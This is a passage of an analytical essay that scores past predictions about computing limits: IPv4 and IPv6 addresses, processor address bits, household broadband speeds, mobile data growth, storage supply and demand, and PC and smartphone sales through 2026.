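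In 2010 Cerf wrote that the internet must move to IPv6, but fifteen years after the pool ran out there is still no shared sense of urgency about doing so, according to APNIC's *IP addresses through 2025* (2026). About 30 billion devices share some 3 billion IPv4 addresses through network address translation, or NAT. A home router, for example, gives each device a private address that works only inside the home network. When a laptop contacts a website, the router replaces the laptop's address with its own public address and a port number, a 16-bit label that distinguishes one connection from another. It records the substitution so that it can deliver the reply. Port numbers therefore work as extra address bits, and many customers can also share an address by using it at different times.

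The drawback of NAT is that computers outside the network can't start a connection to a device behind the router. This hardly matters to people who mostly use phones and browsers to reach large services, and services that could not work through NAT have disappeared from the public internet. The engineers of the early 1990s predicted roughly the right number of devices but wrongly assumed that every device would need its own address.

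Falling address prices are further evidence that the shortage eased. An IPv4 address sold for just under $10 before 2016 and for $45 to $60 at the end of 2021. The average price halved during 2025 to about $22 by early January 2026, and APNIC judges that supply now far exceeds demand. Network operators interviewed for RIPE NCC's *The State of IPv4 and the Evolving Transfer Landscape* expected IPv4 to remain the main protocol for another decade or two.

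### Where "enough" still holds

Processors with 64-bit addresses have been on sale since 1992, and nobody has needed a longer format. Manufacturers have so far built only some of the 64 bits into their chips, though, and have had to add more. The Intel-compatible version, introduced in 2003, at first allowed 46-bit physical addresses, or 64 TB of memory. In 2017, as Brown reported in *Zack's Kernel News*, a developer pointed out that Intel and others were about to move to 52 bits. Linux kernel documentation's *5-level paging* explains that some vendors already offered servers with 64 TB. Adding one more layer to the tables that translate program addresses into physical ones raised the limit to 4,096 TB, which the Linux developers said "ought to be enough for anybody".

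These servers provide another check on the working rule. The largest memories grew from 32 bits in 1994 to 46 bits in about 2017, or 0.61 bits a year. At 0.5 to 0.67 bits a year from 1994, memory will fill a 64-bit address space between 2042 and 2058.

RISC-V's *RV128I Base Integer Instruction Set, Version 1.7*, part of the manual for an open processor standard, gives an earlier date. It suggests that programs might need more than 64 bits of address space before 2030, and it drafts a 128-bit version of the standard. The estimate starts from a supercomputer with over a petabyte of memory, which would take more than 50 bits to address if all of it were in a single address space. Supercomputers generally divide their memory among thousands of separate machines, so the largest single server is the better guide, and its memory size suggests a date in the 2040s or later. Mashey guessed in 2006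 that 128-bit computers would arrive between 2020 and 2040, if ever.

IPv6 has less room than its 128 bits suggest. The address plan reserves 64 bits for the device and normally another 16 for networks within one site, which leaves 48 bits to number the sites, enough for 281 trillion. APNIC counts 10.5 billion site-sized blocks in public use, or 0.0037 per cent of that number. The registries have allocated about three times as many, and the allocated total would have to double 13 more times to fill the space. It grew by about 2 per cent in 2025, and at that rate filling the space would take four centuries.

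Careless allocation could use up the space sooner. In 2023 one registry gave the American bank Capital One a block with room for 4.3 billion sites, as many as IPv4 has addresses. That block was 88 per cent of all the IPv6 space allocated that year. IPv4 had too few addresses to sustain its own wasteful early allocations, but IPv6 has enough to sustain allocations like this for a long time.

The number of spare address bits made the difference in each case. When IBM launched its System/360 mainframes in 1964, a large one had at most 1 MB of memory, and the 24-bit address allowed 16 MB. That left four spare bits, enough for six to eight years under the working rule. The VAX had ten spare bits, and the first 64-bit machines had about 32. If memory grows twice as fast as the designer expected, four spare bits run out within three or four years, while 32 last at least 24 years.

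| Limit | Adopted | First workaround or replacement | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM System/360, 24 bits | 1964 | 31-bit mode, 1983 | 19 |
| PDP-11, 16 bits | 1970 | Memory management, about 1972 | 2 |
| Internet network numbers, 8 bits | 1974 | Address classes, 1981 | 7 |
| IPv4, 32 bits | 1977 | Flexible block sizes, 1993 | 16 |
| VAX, 32 bits | 1977 | 64-bit successor, 1992 | 15 |
| Motorola 68000, 24 bits | 1979 | 32-bit version, 1984 | 5 |
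| Intel-compatible 64-bit chips, first 46 physical bits | 2003 | 52-bit extension, about 2017 | 14 |
| 64-bit address format | 1992 | None by 2026 | 34 so far |
| IPv6, 128 bits | 1995 | None by 2026 | 31 so far |

The System/360's score is generous, because in 1970 IBM began giving each program its own 16 MB address space. If that counts as a workaround, the score drops to six years.

### Whether the designers were wrong or just economical

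A short address limit doesn't necessarily reflect a failed forecast, because each address bit adds to the cost of every machine built. Mashey was told that IBM chose 24 bits because 32 would have slowed one cheap early model. He concedes that Digital would have struggled to meet its price target for the PDP-11 with 32-bit hardware, although he thinks the company also underestimated how fast memory prices would fall. The PDP-11 brought in most of Digital's revenue and profit from the early 1970s to the early 1980s, and a slower or more expensive machine might not have. Cerf's choice of 32 bits looks reasonable for a similar reason, since 128-bit addresses would have added 24 bytes to every packet in a network that might never have left the laboratory.

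This objection is right about several rows of the table. IBM's 24 bits and Cerf's 32 were compromises, and there is no sign that the people who chose them thought demand would stop there. Their scores measure how quickly demand grew, but the choices should not count as failed predictions. The eight-bit network number should count as one, because Cerf and Kahn said in print that it would be sufficient. The PDP-11 should too, because its designers set out to fix the shortage of addresses and later admitted that their fix did not last long. The VAX's 32 bits also came with a forecast, which was roughly right.

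The economical designers underestimated how hard it would be to change their decision later. IBM's programmers stored other information in the eight unused bits beside each 24-bit address, so their programs broke if the machine read all 32 bits as an address. Motorola repeated the mistake with its 68000 processor in 1979, and some Macintosh software failed when Apple moved to the full 32-bit version in 1987. When Mashey wrote, IBM had not shipped the cheap model for more than 30 years, but its mainframes still had a 24-bit mode, and a program from 1970 was still running in it. Designers of 64-bit chips learned from this and made the hardware reject addresses that use the spare bits.

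## Scoring predictions about bandwidth and storage

An address format runs out at an exact point, but no exact point marks when a household's broadband or storage stops being enough. A slow line still delivers a film, though later or at lower quality, and someone with a full disk can delete files. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the same household has enough and both be right, because they are measuring different things.

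### Three measures of a household's broadband

In *The history of telecoms is at an end*, the telecommunications engineer William Webb calculates that a home needs 21 megabits a second (Mbps) for one person to watch 4K video while two others watch in high definition (HD). He uses Netflix's recommendations of 15 Mbps for 4K and 3 Mbps for HD. If the three watch for three hours every evening on a gigabit connection, they use at most 21 of the 1,000 Mbps they pay for. They download about 850 gigabytes a month, which averages 2.6 Mbps over the whole day.

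These numbers change for different reasons. A price cut on fast packages can raise the speed people buy without changing peak or total use. Longer viewing raises the total without raising the peak. Better compression lowers both the peak and the total, as it already has. In 2016 Netflix recommended 25 Mbps for 4K and 5 Mbps for HD.

Downloads complicate matters because they can use any speed. Fetching a file of V gigabytes in t seconds takes a speed of

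s = 8,000·V / t

in Mbps. A 5-gigabyte file takes 27 minutes at 25 Mbps and 40 seconds at a gigabit, and anyone who wants it within five minutes needs 133 Mbps. So the speed a household "needs" depends partly on its patience.

### Australia's 25 megabits

In April 2013 Tony Abbott, then leader of Australia's opposition, launched a A$29.5 billion broadband policy. According to a transcript quoted by Gizmodo Australia, he said a 25 Mbps line could carry four HD programmes at once to four people in different parts of the house, so it would be "enough, more than enough, for the average household". His claim specifies the resource, the unit and the users, but not a price or a date.

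The policy suggests that Abbott meant the later 2010s. The Conversation reported that it promised most Australians at least 25 Mbps by the end of 2016 and at least 50 Mbps by 2019. He had little reason to promise the higher speed if he thought 25 Mbps would always be enough.

He was roughly right about peak speed. He allowed just over 6 Mbps for each HD stream, more than Netflix recommended in 2016 or 2024. His estimate was weakest for 4K, because a single stream needed the whole 25 Mbps in 2016. By 2024, a 25 Mbps line could carry one 4K and three HD streams with 1 Mbps to spare.

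A later Labor government mocked the remark on an Australian Government web page that compares download times. A 5-gigabyte file takes about half an hour at 25 Mbps and under a minute on full fibre. Abbott's opponents had an obvious motive for choosing that measure, but the complaint is fair because his calculation left out waiting time. It also left no margin, although a network has to serve for decades and one that can only just handle an average evening's viewing will frustrate households that use more.

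### The British forecast for 2023

The Broadband Stakeholder Group (BSG), which advises the UK government, commissioned a more careful forecast from the consultancy Communications Chambers (2013). The consultants combined profiles of the speed each application uses with profiles of how people use those applications. According to The Media Leader's *Demand for greater bandwidth speeds to grow over next decade*, they concluded that the average household would need 19 Mbps by 2023 and the top 1 per cent would need 35 to 39 Mbps. They expected compression to improve, and they warned that forecasting traffic volume differs from forecasting speed.

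This claim can be scored because it gives a number, a population and a date. Webb's household needed 21 Mbps in 2024 with three people watching at once, which is probably more simultaneous viewing than in a typical home on most evenings. The forecast for peak streaming speed was therefore close, and may have been slightly too high. Webb's figures on fixed-line growth come from the same consultancy, but his speeds come from Netflix, so this is a reasonably independent check.

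19 Mbps was probably far too low as a guide to what people would buy. Webb mentions customers who pay for more than 50 Mbps and notice no improvement. His predictions from 2000, which he considers mostly good, also included an average of 60 Mbps to the home by 2020. These views are consistent because people buy more speed than they use.

The strongest objection at the time came from KC, the main telecoms company in Hull. ISPreview's *Hull ISP KC Calls UK Broadband Speed Demand Study a Dangerous Red* (2013) points out that the result depended heavily on how long users would wait for a download or for a video to start. According to Choose's *BSG*, the BSG report itself cautioned against treating its result as "a magic number". Governments still used such numbers. Crikey reports that the official cost-benefit analysis of Australia's national network was based on a sister forecast, which gave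 a median of 15 Mbps by 2023 and at least 43 Mbps for the top 5 per cent.

### Gigabit speeds in Kansas City

In February 2013, when Google was selling gigabit connections in Kansas City, Time Warner Cable's finance chief, Irene Esteves, told an investor conference, "We just don't see the need of delivering that to consumers." As evidence, she said that only a very small fraction of customers chose the company's fastest packages, according to *Time Warner Cable*, a post by Freshly Exhumed on the news site Slashdot.

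The prices undermine that evidence. *Time Warner Cable, Verizon Insist You Don't Want or Need Gigabit Broadband* (Dampier, 2013), a post on a consumer-advocacy blog, reports that the company offered most of the country no more than 50 Mbps for downloads and 5 Mbps for uploads. It charged at least $10 more for this than Google did for 1,000 Mbps in both directions, so each megabit of download speed cost more than twenty times as much as Google's. Low sales at that price are weak evidence of how many people would buy at Google's price, and BGR (2013) describes consumers lining up for the Google service.

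Esteves had a better case about how much bandwidth customers use. More than a decade later, Webb's household at its busiest would still use only about 2 per cent of a gigabit line (21 of 1,000 megabits per second, though his article says 5 per cent). But customers may also value short waits and a connection they never have to think about, which average use doesn't measure.

### When mobile data stops growing

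In *The 5G Myth* (2016), Webb fitted an S-shaped curve to mobile traffic data from 2007 onwards and forecast that growth would fall to near zero around 2027. This is the boldest of these forecasts and the easiest to check, because it concerns total data and gives a date. Webb argues that most mobile traffic is video, that people watch one stream at a time and have limited hours to watch, and that the move from broadcast television to online video is nearly complete. Phone screens are also so small that operators can hold video to 1 Mbps without viewers noticing.

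By his 2024 account, annual traffic growth fell from around 75 per cent in 2013 to around 20 per cent in 2023, an average decline of 5.5 percentage points a year. If the decline continued at that rate, growth would be 14.5 per cent in 2024, 9 per cent in 2025 and 3.5 per cent in 2026. Traffic would rise by about 29 per cent in total from 2023 to 2026 and then stop growing.

A standard S-curve, the logistic, levels off more gently than this. If Q is traffic and K its ceiling, then

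Q(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where r is the early growth rate and t₀ the date when traffic reaches half the ceiling. Its growth rate at any moment is r(1 − Q/K), which shrinks with the room left below the ceiling and never quite reaches zero. A fair test in 2027 is therefore whether growth has fallen to low single digits.

The sceptical prediction has held up well so far. Cerillion, a telecoms software supplier, quotes figures from the UK regulator Ofcom showing that mobile data use grew by 24.6 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2020 and by 7.7 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2024. The later figure is already below Webb's line for 2024, although the pandemic may have distorted the earlier one. Australia doesn't fit, as Webb (2025) acknowledged in *The End of Telecoms History*, slides for an Australian audience, which note that growth there had been relatively low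 until 2022. Even Marsden (2026), who makes a case for more radio spectrum in *Why Mobile May Need More Spectrum*, accepts that traffic growth has declined.

Traffic can grow by a larger amount each year even as its growth rate falls. If the growth rate fell in a straight line, as Webb describes, traffic in 2023 was about 38 times the 2013 level, and the amount added in 2023 was about 15 times the amount added in 2013. Network planners have to provide for the amount added each year, which by this arithmetic peaked only in about 2022. An operator that stopped expanding its network when the growth rate first began to fall would have run out of capacity very quickly.

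Webb knows that forecasts of a limit to demand have a poor reputation, and he repeats the 640K legend about Bill Gates as if it were true. He says his own forecast is different because he has predicted technology well before, and because investors will no longer pay for networks in the hope that uses will appear. The second reason concerns supply, since traffic could level off if operators stop building, even though people would have used more at a lower price. A plateau in 2027 would therefore not by itself prove that demand had reached its limit.

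The most likely source of new growth is AI. Breakingviews' *Peak data growth is a quiet win for telcos* notes that language models have so far added far more load to technology companies' data centres than to mobile networks, but that agents running constantly on customers' phones could change this. Webb estimates that any new use would have to add the equivalent of about an hour of video per person per day to make a material difference. At 1 Mbps that is 450 megabytes, or roughly 100 million tokens of plain text. An agent that mostly exchanged text with its servers would add little traffic, but one that continuously sent video from a camera could exceed the threshold on its own.

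| Claim | Horizon | Speed bought | Peak speed used | Total data moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott: 25 Mbps is enough (2013) | None stated | Not addressed | About right for streaming, with no margin | Not addressed |
| BSG: 19 Mbps for the average home (2013) | 2023 | Probably far too low | Close for streaming | Not addressed |
| Esteves: no need for gigabit (2013) | The present | Unproven at Google's price | Right | Not addressed |
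| Webb: mobile growth near zero (2016) | About 2027 | Not addressed | Not addressed | On course, except in Australia |

The sceptics were right about how much speed households use at once, and Webb has been right about mobile growth. Their predictions were less accurate when they assumed that measured use showed what people would pay for.

### Enough storage for everything

Storage has a similar set of measures: the data people and machines create, the data somebody keeps, and the data that disks and tapes can hold. The computer scientist Michael Lesk, in *How Much Information Is There In the World?*, compared the first with the last in 1997. He concluded that by the year 2000 the world would be able to save everything people wrote, said, performed or photographed. His annual estimates, in petabytes (millions of gigabytes), were these:

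| Kind of information | Petabytes a year |
|---|---|
| New writing, worldwide | 0.16 |
| Cinema films, worldwide | 0.17 |
| Recorded music, worldwide | 0.06 |
| Television, worldwide, without repeats | 80 |
| Photographs, worldwide | 520 |
| Telephone calls, United States | 4,000 |

Lesk's figure for photographs contains an error. He assumed 52 billion photographs of 10 kilobytes each, which comes to half a petabyte. The error made his case look weaker than it was. With the correct figure, telephone calls make up 98 per cent of the total. He left out home video because much of it was recordings of television programmes.

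For supply, Lesk used a forecast that nearly 12,600 petabytes of storage would be sold in 1998. About 95 per cent of that was magnetic tape, at $1 a gigabyte. Magnetic disks, at $100 to $200 a gigabyte, accounted for 315 petabytes, less than a tenth of what the telephone calls alone would fill. The tape figure also looks doubtful, since two industry experts he cites estimated that only 200 petabytes of tape were sold in 1995. Lesk claimed only that disk would suffice for everything with any professional involvement, a much smaller quantity.

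It is hard to establish whether he was right in 2000, but a later study gives him some support. The market-research firm IDC counted all the digital information created, captured or copied in a year. Its first report, *The Expanding Digital Universe* (Gantz, Reinsel and colleagues, 2007), predicted that in 2007 this total would exceed available storage for the first time, with 255 exabytes of information and 246 of storage (an exabyte is 1,000 petabytes). If that was the first time, there had been room for everything until then, including copies. About three quarters of the total was copies, so the original material would still have fitted easily in 2007.

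The best part of Lesk's paper is its forecast of new demand for storage. People who cite him as having wrongly predicted saturation also overlook this forecast. He wrote that most storage would have to hold information generated by computers, because "there won't be enough of anything else". He also predicted that a human being would never look at the typical piece of information.

### Data created against storage available

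IDC reached the opposite conclusion to Lesk. Its 2007 report forecast that data would grow by 57 per cent a year to 2010 and storage by 35 per cent. *The Diverse and Exploding Digital Universe* (Gantz, Chute and colleagues, 2008) raised the estimate for 2007 to 281 exabytes of data, against 264 exabytes of storage (a figure reported by ARN). The forecast of 988 exabytes for 2010 was also too low, and IDC (2012) revised the figure to 1,227.

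The gap widened roughly as those growth rates imply. In 2007, storage could hold 94 per cent of the data created that year. Multiplying that share by 1.35/1.57 for each later year gives 38 per cent in 2013 and 13 per cent in 2020. EMC (2014), the storage manufacturer that sponsored the studies, put the 2013 figure at 33 per cent and forecast less than 15 per cent for 2020. Bekker (2021) reports IDC's figure of 6.7 zettabytes (6,700 exabytes) for installed storage in 2020, about 10 per cent of the data created that year.

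The forecast succeeded on its own measure, but that was a poor measure of shortage because it included streamed films, unrecorded digital television and every intermediate copy. EMC itself said that most data was transient and required no storage. According to IDC, people and organisations kept less than 2 per cent of the new data from 2020 into 2021. That is at most about 1.3 zettabytes, a fifth of the installed capacity. EMC sold storage, so it had reason to like a chart in which data outgrew storage capacity, and a reader could easily have mistaken the chart for a forecast of unmet demand.

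How much data people keep also depends on the cost of storing it. Lesk (2012), in *One in a Million*, gives an extreme example. The sensors at the CERN accelerator would produce about 30 exabytes a year if physicists saved everything, but automatic filters reduce that to about 2 petabytes. A disk manufacturer could not have used the amount of data created to predict how much storage CERN would buy.

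### What filled the disks

Pictures were the first kind of data to exceed Lesk's assumptions. Gantz and colleagues reported that one digital photograph could take a megabyte or more, a hundred times the size he had assumed, and that people took about 250 billion of them in 2006, five times his figure. IDC also expected camcorder use to double between 2006 and 2010 and the number of digital surveillance cameras to grow more than tenfold. Voice, the largest part of Lesk's total, made up nearly 20 per cent of the data created in 2006. IDC expected its share to fall considerably, because calls were not getting longer and compression was improving.

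Businesses kept more data because storage had become cheap. An insurance claim might now include several megabytes of photographs. Wal-Mart's customer database reportedly grew from 110 terabytes in 2000 to 500 terabytes in 2004. Companies archived email, backed up their transaction records, and expected to record more telephone calls and website histories for legal reasons. In 2012, Lesk described the change as a move from "just in time" to "just in case", in which people went from measuring what they needed to know to collecting whatever anyone might want later. He said sensors were the largest source of new digital information, and that people rarely look at what security cameras record.

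AI adds to storage demand because old data has become useful for training. 快科技's *别只盯着GPU了！西部数据揭AI真相* (2026), a Chinese technology report, lists what AI operators keep on hard drives: training data, earlier versions, logs, video and backups. Faster solid-state storage holds data in current use. Operators are also moving intermediate results from inference out of expensive chip memory and into shared storage, so a memory shortage partly turns into demand for storage.

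### Storage demand in 2026

Seagate and Western Digital, two of the main makers of hard drives, report a shortage. Shilov (2026) wrote in July, in *Seagate to start qualifying record-setting 50TB HDDs in 2027*, that Seagate had sold most of its drives through 2028. 鲍 (2026), in *希捷电话会*, a Chinese account of the company's October earnings call, says Seagate shipped 220 exabytes in the quarter, 90 per cent of them to data centres. That is an annual rate of 880 exabytes, compared with just over 700 exabytes added by all suppliers in 2018, on every kind of medium, according to StorageNewsletter's *Storage Capacity More Than Doubling WW by 2023 at 12ZB*.

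Prices are more convincing evidence of the storage shortage than order books. 鲍 reports in *西部数据电话会* that Western Digital's average price per terabyte rose by 28 per cent in a year while its revenue rose by 55 per cent, which implies that it sold about 21 per cent more capacity at much higher prices. Buyers who had enough storage would not have bought more at those prices. A claim made in 2026 that demand for storage had reached its limit at 2026 prices would be wrong.

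The shortage is partly the manufacturers' choice, because both companies have declined to build more drives and are instead fitting more data on each one. Seagate plans to keep capital spending at 4 to 6 per cent of revenue. IDC had already described storage expansion as marked by "uncertainty and restraint" in its *Worldwide Global StorageSphere Forecast, 2025–2029* (2025). The manufacturers also have an interest in telling investors that orders stretch to 2030. Customers who fear a shortage tend to order early, as buyers of network equipment did before the fibre glut of 2001.

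Seagate says it can increase the capacity it ships to data centres by about 25 per cent a year without making more drives. In the quarter it reported in July, shipments to data centres were 49 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to IT之家's *希捷：机械硬盘供应缺口进一步扩大* (2026), and the company still said the supply gap was widening. If demand keeps growing at that rate, storage will stay scarce and expensive. If growth slows to 25 per cent, the existing factories can keep up, but they would still need time to clear the backlog.

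## Telling real saturation from demand that moved elsewhere

Hard-drive makers cannot keep up with orders in 2026, but PC sales are falling and have been well below their peak for most of the past decade. A forecaster could conclude from PC sales alone that people have all the computing they want, or from hard-drive orders alone that there is never enough.

Demand for a computing resource has reached its limit only if sales or use stop growing for several years while the quality-adjusted price keeps falling, and no other use of the resource is growing fast enough to make up the difference. If prices are rising, people may want more but be unable to afford it. If another use is making up the difference, demand has moved, and the resource as a whole has not reached its limit.

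Sales and use need separate checks, because people can buy fewer machines each year without using them any less:

annual sales = new owners + (devices in use ÷ average life)

Once nearly everyone who wants a device has one, sales depend mostly on how long owners keep their devices. If they keep them for five years instead of four, annual sales fall by a fifth, even though just as many people use them.

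### PCs and smartphones past their peak

PC shipments peaked in 2011. They fell further after the market-research firm Gartner (2014) counted a seventh consecutive quarterly decline at the end of 2013 and announced that the industry had bottomed out. The Next Web's *Gartner* (2014) gives the firm's total for 2013 as 315.9 million, and Gartner (2017) put the 2016 total at 270 million, about 15 per cent lower. Sales jumped during the pandemic, when people had to work and study at home, but they set no new annual record and soon fell back.

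The table's 2012 and 2013 figures come from ITPro Today's *2013 PC Sales*, which averages Gartner's and IDC's figures. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from Ubrani and Bouchard's *2025 Holiday PC Shipments Exceed Expectations as Vendors Accelerate Inventory Purchases* (2026). The forecasts are IDC's, as reported in TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026).

| Year | PCs shipped (millions) | Smartphones shipped (millions) |
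|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 350 | |
| 2013 | 315 | |
| 2016 | 270 | 1,473 |
| 2017 | | 1,462 |
| 2024 | 263 | |
| 2025 | 285, later revised to 297 | 1,260 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 255 | 1,090 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 227 | 953 |

The revised figure for 2025 is the sum of quarterly numbers that IDC published in 2026. Gartner's total for the same year was only a little over 270 million, so small differences between rows mean little, but the long decline is much larger than these discrepancies. If the number of PCs in use was the same in 2024 as in 2012, the average PC was lasting about a third longer, for example just over five years instead of four.

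Smartphone shipments stopped growing about five years later. According to Circuits Assembly, IDC initially counted 1.473 billion phones in 2016 and 1.472 billion in 2017, and thought consumers were in no rush to upgrade to expensive new flagships. IDC (2018) soon lowered the 2017 figure to 1.462 billion but still forecast 1.679 billion for 2022. IDC (2026) counted 1.26 billion in 2025, a quarter below that forecast even three years after its target date. The forecast was too high, the opposite of IBM's error with the 650, because it extended a growth curve after the market had filled up.

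PCs pass the test from 2012 to 2024, since a given level of performance kept getting cheaper and people still bought fewer machines. The case for smartphones is slightly weaker. The World Economic Forum's *The number of smartphones shipped between 2016 and 2017 was virtually unchanged* (2018) linked the standstill to near-saturation in many regions and to improvements that users barely noticed. But Gartner (2018) also blamed a lack of good, very cheap smartphones for owners of basic phones. Those people still wanted to upgrade but could not find a suitable phone at a price they would pay.

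### Why the falls of 2026 don't count

The drops in 2026 are steeper. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) reports that PC shipments in the third quarter were 20.1 per cent lower than a year earlier. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives a record 22 per cent fall in smartphone shipments for the same quarter. These drops are not proof of saturation, because prices were rising.

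IDC estimates that AI customers have secured roughly half of the available memory production. Average prices rose by 47 per cent for working memory and 63 per cent for flash storage in the second quarter. Counterpoint Research, cited in Prokerala's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026), says memory makers favour AI and servers because they earn higher margins there. Phone makers have responded by raising prices, putting less memory in each phone and dropping cheap models. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Part of the PC slump also came from sellers stocking up early in the year to get ahead of the price rises.

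Forecasts for PCs and smartphones imply that the price elasticity of demand is a little below one. Earlier in 2026, IDC forecast that the average PC would cost 18.3 per cent more that year and that shipments would fall by 11.3 per cent, which implies that total spending would rise by about 5 per cent. For smartphones in 2027, Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, reports a forecast price rise of 16.5 per cent, to $682. With the expected 12.6 per cent drop in shipments, spending would rise by about 2 per cent. This evidence is rough, because average prices also rise when the cheapest models disappear, but it fits Marshall's view that demand becomes less elastic as buyers get close to having all they want.

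PC demand may well have plateaued even apart from the shortage. Hunt (2026) reports in *Think PC prices are bad now?* that IDC's analysts do not expect PC sales to rebound even if demand for AI cools. Their earlier, more optimistic forecast had PC shipments recovering to 294 million in 2030, still below the 2025 level and about a sixth below 2012.

### The "good enough" argument

A decade before PC sales peaked, people were saying that PCs were fast enough. Michael Bass of Hewlett-Packard and Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School made the fullest case in IEEE Spectrum (2002), drawing on Christensen's studies of how established companies lose their markets.

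In their account, an industry's early products fall short of what most customers need, so companies compete on performance. Engineers have to design all the parts together to get the best performance, which favours companies that make everything themselves. But the technology improves faster than customers' needs grow, until the less demanding customers have more performance than they can use and stop paying extra for speed. They will still pay for reliability, convenience or a version tailored to their needs. Standard parts are now good enough for these customers, and specialised suppliers take over the lower end of the market while the established company concentrates on its most demanding and profitable customers.

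Bass and Christensen argued that microprocessors had reached this point. Windows XP, then Microsoft's newest operating system, ran well on a Pentium III, which was about half as fast as the Pentium 4 that Intel was selling. Most people used their PCs for word processing, email and the web. PC sales had just fallen for the first time since 1985.

Others in the industry agreed. Ganssle, an embedded systems engineer and writer, wrote at about the same time that doubling a processor's speed hardly improved real applications, although he also blamed the weak economy for the fall in sales. Bob Colwell, who had led the design of several generations of Intel's Pentium chips, warned in his 2004 lecture *Things CPU architects need to think about* that buyers might not keep paying for performance once it was good enough. ACM Queue's *The Inevitability of Reconfigurable Systems*, from 2003, stated that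 "the PC now satisfies most users."

PC makers were selling fewer than 150 million machines a year when that article appeared, and 350 million by 2012. Existing owners may well have had all the speed they wanted, but hundreds of millions of people had no PC, and falling prices brought them into the market, just as cheaper peas brought in Marshall's poorer households. Owners' satisfaction with performance is therefore a poor guide to how many units a company will sell.

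The claim that PCs are "good enough" has held up well for performance. The end of Windows 10 support in 2025 drove a wave of upgrades, which suggests that many owners would otherwise have kept their old machines. Slashdot's *"Good Enough" Computers Are the Future* summarises a 2009 blog post by Keir Thomas that went further. Writing as if from 2025, Thomas described a world of ultra-cheap PCs running free software, because even the cheapest chips had all the power most people needed. He was probably right about the chips, but cheap PCs also need cheap memory, and data centres were about to buy that memory.

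### Where the processing went

Bass and Christensen expected chips to keep improving for at least 15 years and did not predict an end to demand for computing. They wrote that three-dimensional games, video editing and speech-to-text still strained the fastest processors, and they expected many of these tasks to run on special-purpose or separate processors.

Games moved to graphics chips, which perform many simple calculations at once. Researchers later found that the same design suited neural networks, including those used for speech recognition, and chip companies developed it into the accelerators that now train and run AI models. Bass and Christensen thought few people regularly ran such demanding software, but they were wrong about that, since smartphones now come with speech recognition.

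Much of the remaining work moved off the PC. A browser on an old laptop can search the web or edit a shared document because a server in a data centre does most of the computing. This is partly why PCs seemed good enough. Ken Olsen had expected a similar arrangement, with people dialling in to a shared machine. Phones took another share of the work, as the ACM Queue article had predicted. The article also predicted that conventional microprocessors would use too much energy for phones, but phone makers kept the microprocessor and added specialised circuits around it.

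Christensen's theory was less successful at predicting where spending would grow. He and Bass expected growth to come increasingly from the lower tiers of the market, and said that the group of customers who want more performance inevitably shrinks as performance improves. They were right about phones and the small chips inside cars and appliances. At the top of the market the opposite happened, because developers of AI models keep finding that more computing gives them better results. The rapid growth in AI capacity that Epoch AI measured comes from customers who can still use more performance than the technology provides.

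### What can cause a true plateau

The simplest cause of real saturation is that people need only one of something. A smartphone owner gains little from a second phone, so once most adults have one, most sales are replacements. If four billion people own smartphones, sales of 1.26 billion a year are enough to replace each one about every 3.2 years. This limits the number of phones but not the number of processors, which people can use without deciding to. Bass and Christensen estimated in 2002 that a household in a rich country might easily own more than a hundred microprocessors, most of them in appliances, toys and cars.

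Human senses set firmer limits to demand. Most people cannot hear sounds above about 20 kilohertz, and a digital recording can capture every frequency below half its sampling rate. The compact disc, which samples at 44.1 kilohertz, therefore covers the normal range of hearing. Sound engineers use higher rates while editing, but the compact disc's rate has been enough for listeners since the early 1980s.

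The same reasoning works for screens. People with normal eyesight can separate details about one sixtieth of a degree apart, so they can use about 60 pixels per degree of view. A 65-inch television seen from 2.5 metres fills about 32 degrees, and 32 × 60 is 1,920, the width in pixels of a high-definition picture. Viewers who have sharper eyesight or sit closer can still benefit from 4K, but hardly anyone would benefit from 16K in an ordinary living room.

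Even after viewers stop noticing extra pixels, game designers can keep adding realism by doing more computing for each pixel. A 4K screen that refreshes 60 times a second shows about 500 million pixels a second. A game that uses 1,000 operations on each pixel needs half a trillion operations a second. If it uses 100,000 to make light and shadow more realistic, it needs 50 trillion.

People can watch or listen for at most 24 hours a day, which limits how much data they can use this way. Someone who played CD-quality music around the clock would use about 15 gigabytes a day, and no price cut could raise that. Webb's forecast for mobile traffic relies on the same limit. The limit doesn't apply when no person is watching or listening, as with the security recordings Lesk described or AI agents that work while their owners sleep.

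A missing complement can also hold demand back, as it did for Ganssle's disappointed upgraders. By 2003 the PC's processor ran more than 600 times as fast as in the original IBM PC, according to ACM Queue, but its main memory was only five to seven times faster. A faster processor often spent more of its time waiting for data. Buyers who saw little benefit had therefore run into a memory limit as much as a limit to their needs.

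Skills can also be the missing part. An industry roadmap that Bass and Christensen cite found that the number of transistors a chip could hold was growing by 60 per cent a year, while the number designers could fit into new circuits was growing by 20 per cent. At those rates, a team that could fill a whole chip would be able to fill only about a quarter of one five years later. Designers got around this largely by reusing circuit blocks. Graphics chips and AI accelerators take reuse furthest, repeating the same arithmetic unit thousands of times.

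The number of users, what they can perceive and the hours they have therefore limit demand for particular products and for data that people consume directly. Only a shortage of complements, such as software or skills, can plausibly hold back computing as a whole, because it can affect every use at once. This shortage is also the least permanent limit, since anyone who fills it stands to make money.

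### Fixing in advance what counts as the same resource

Someone who believes that demand for computing never runs out can answer every plateau by saying that demand moved. If any new use anywhere counts, no evidence could prove them wrong. Similarly, Jevons's forecast about coal failed, but an admirer could say he was right about energy because Britain also turned to oil and gas.

Telling the two apart requires defining the resource before looking at the outcome. A workable rule is that two uses draw on the same resource if suppliers can switch output between them without building new factories. Memory chips meet this test, which is why data centres could outbid phone buyers for them in 2026. Finished PCs do not, because unsold laptops cannot be sold to data centres as AI equipment. Processors fall in between. The same factory can make PC chips and AI accelerators, so its owner can treat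 them as one resource, but a company that designs only PC chips cannot.

The definition also needs a time limit. For an investor, the useful life of the equipment is a sensible one, because new uses that arrive after the machines are scrapped do not help recover their cost.

Under fixed definitions, the "good enough" claims of 2002 and 2003 get different scores depending on what they covered:

| What the claim covered | How it turned out |
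|---|---|
| Speed for which ordinary PC users would pay extra | Largely right |
| Number of PCs sold each year | Wrong for nearly a decade, then right |
| Processors of every kind | Wrong: smartphones alone came to exceed a billion a year |
| Total computing | Wrong |

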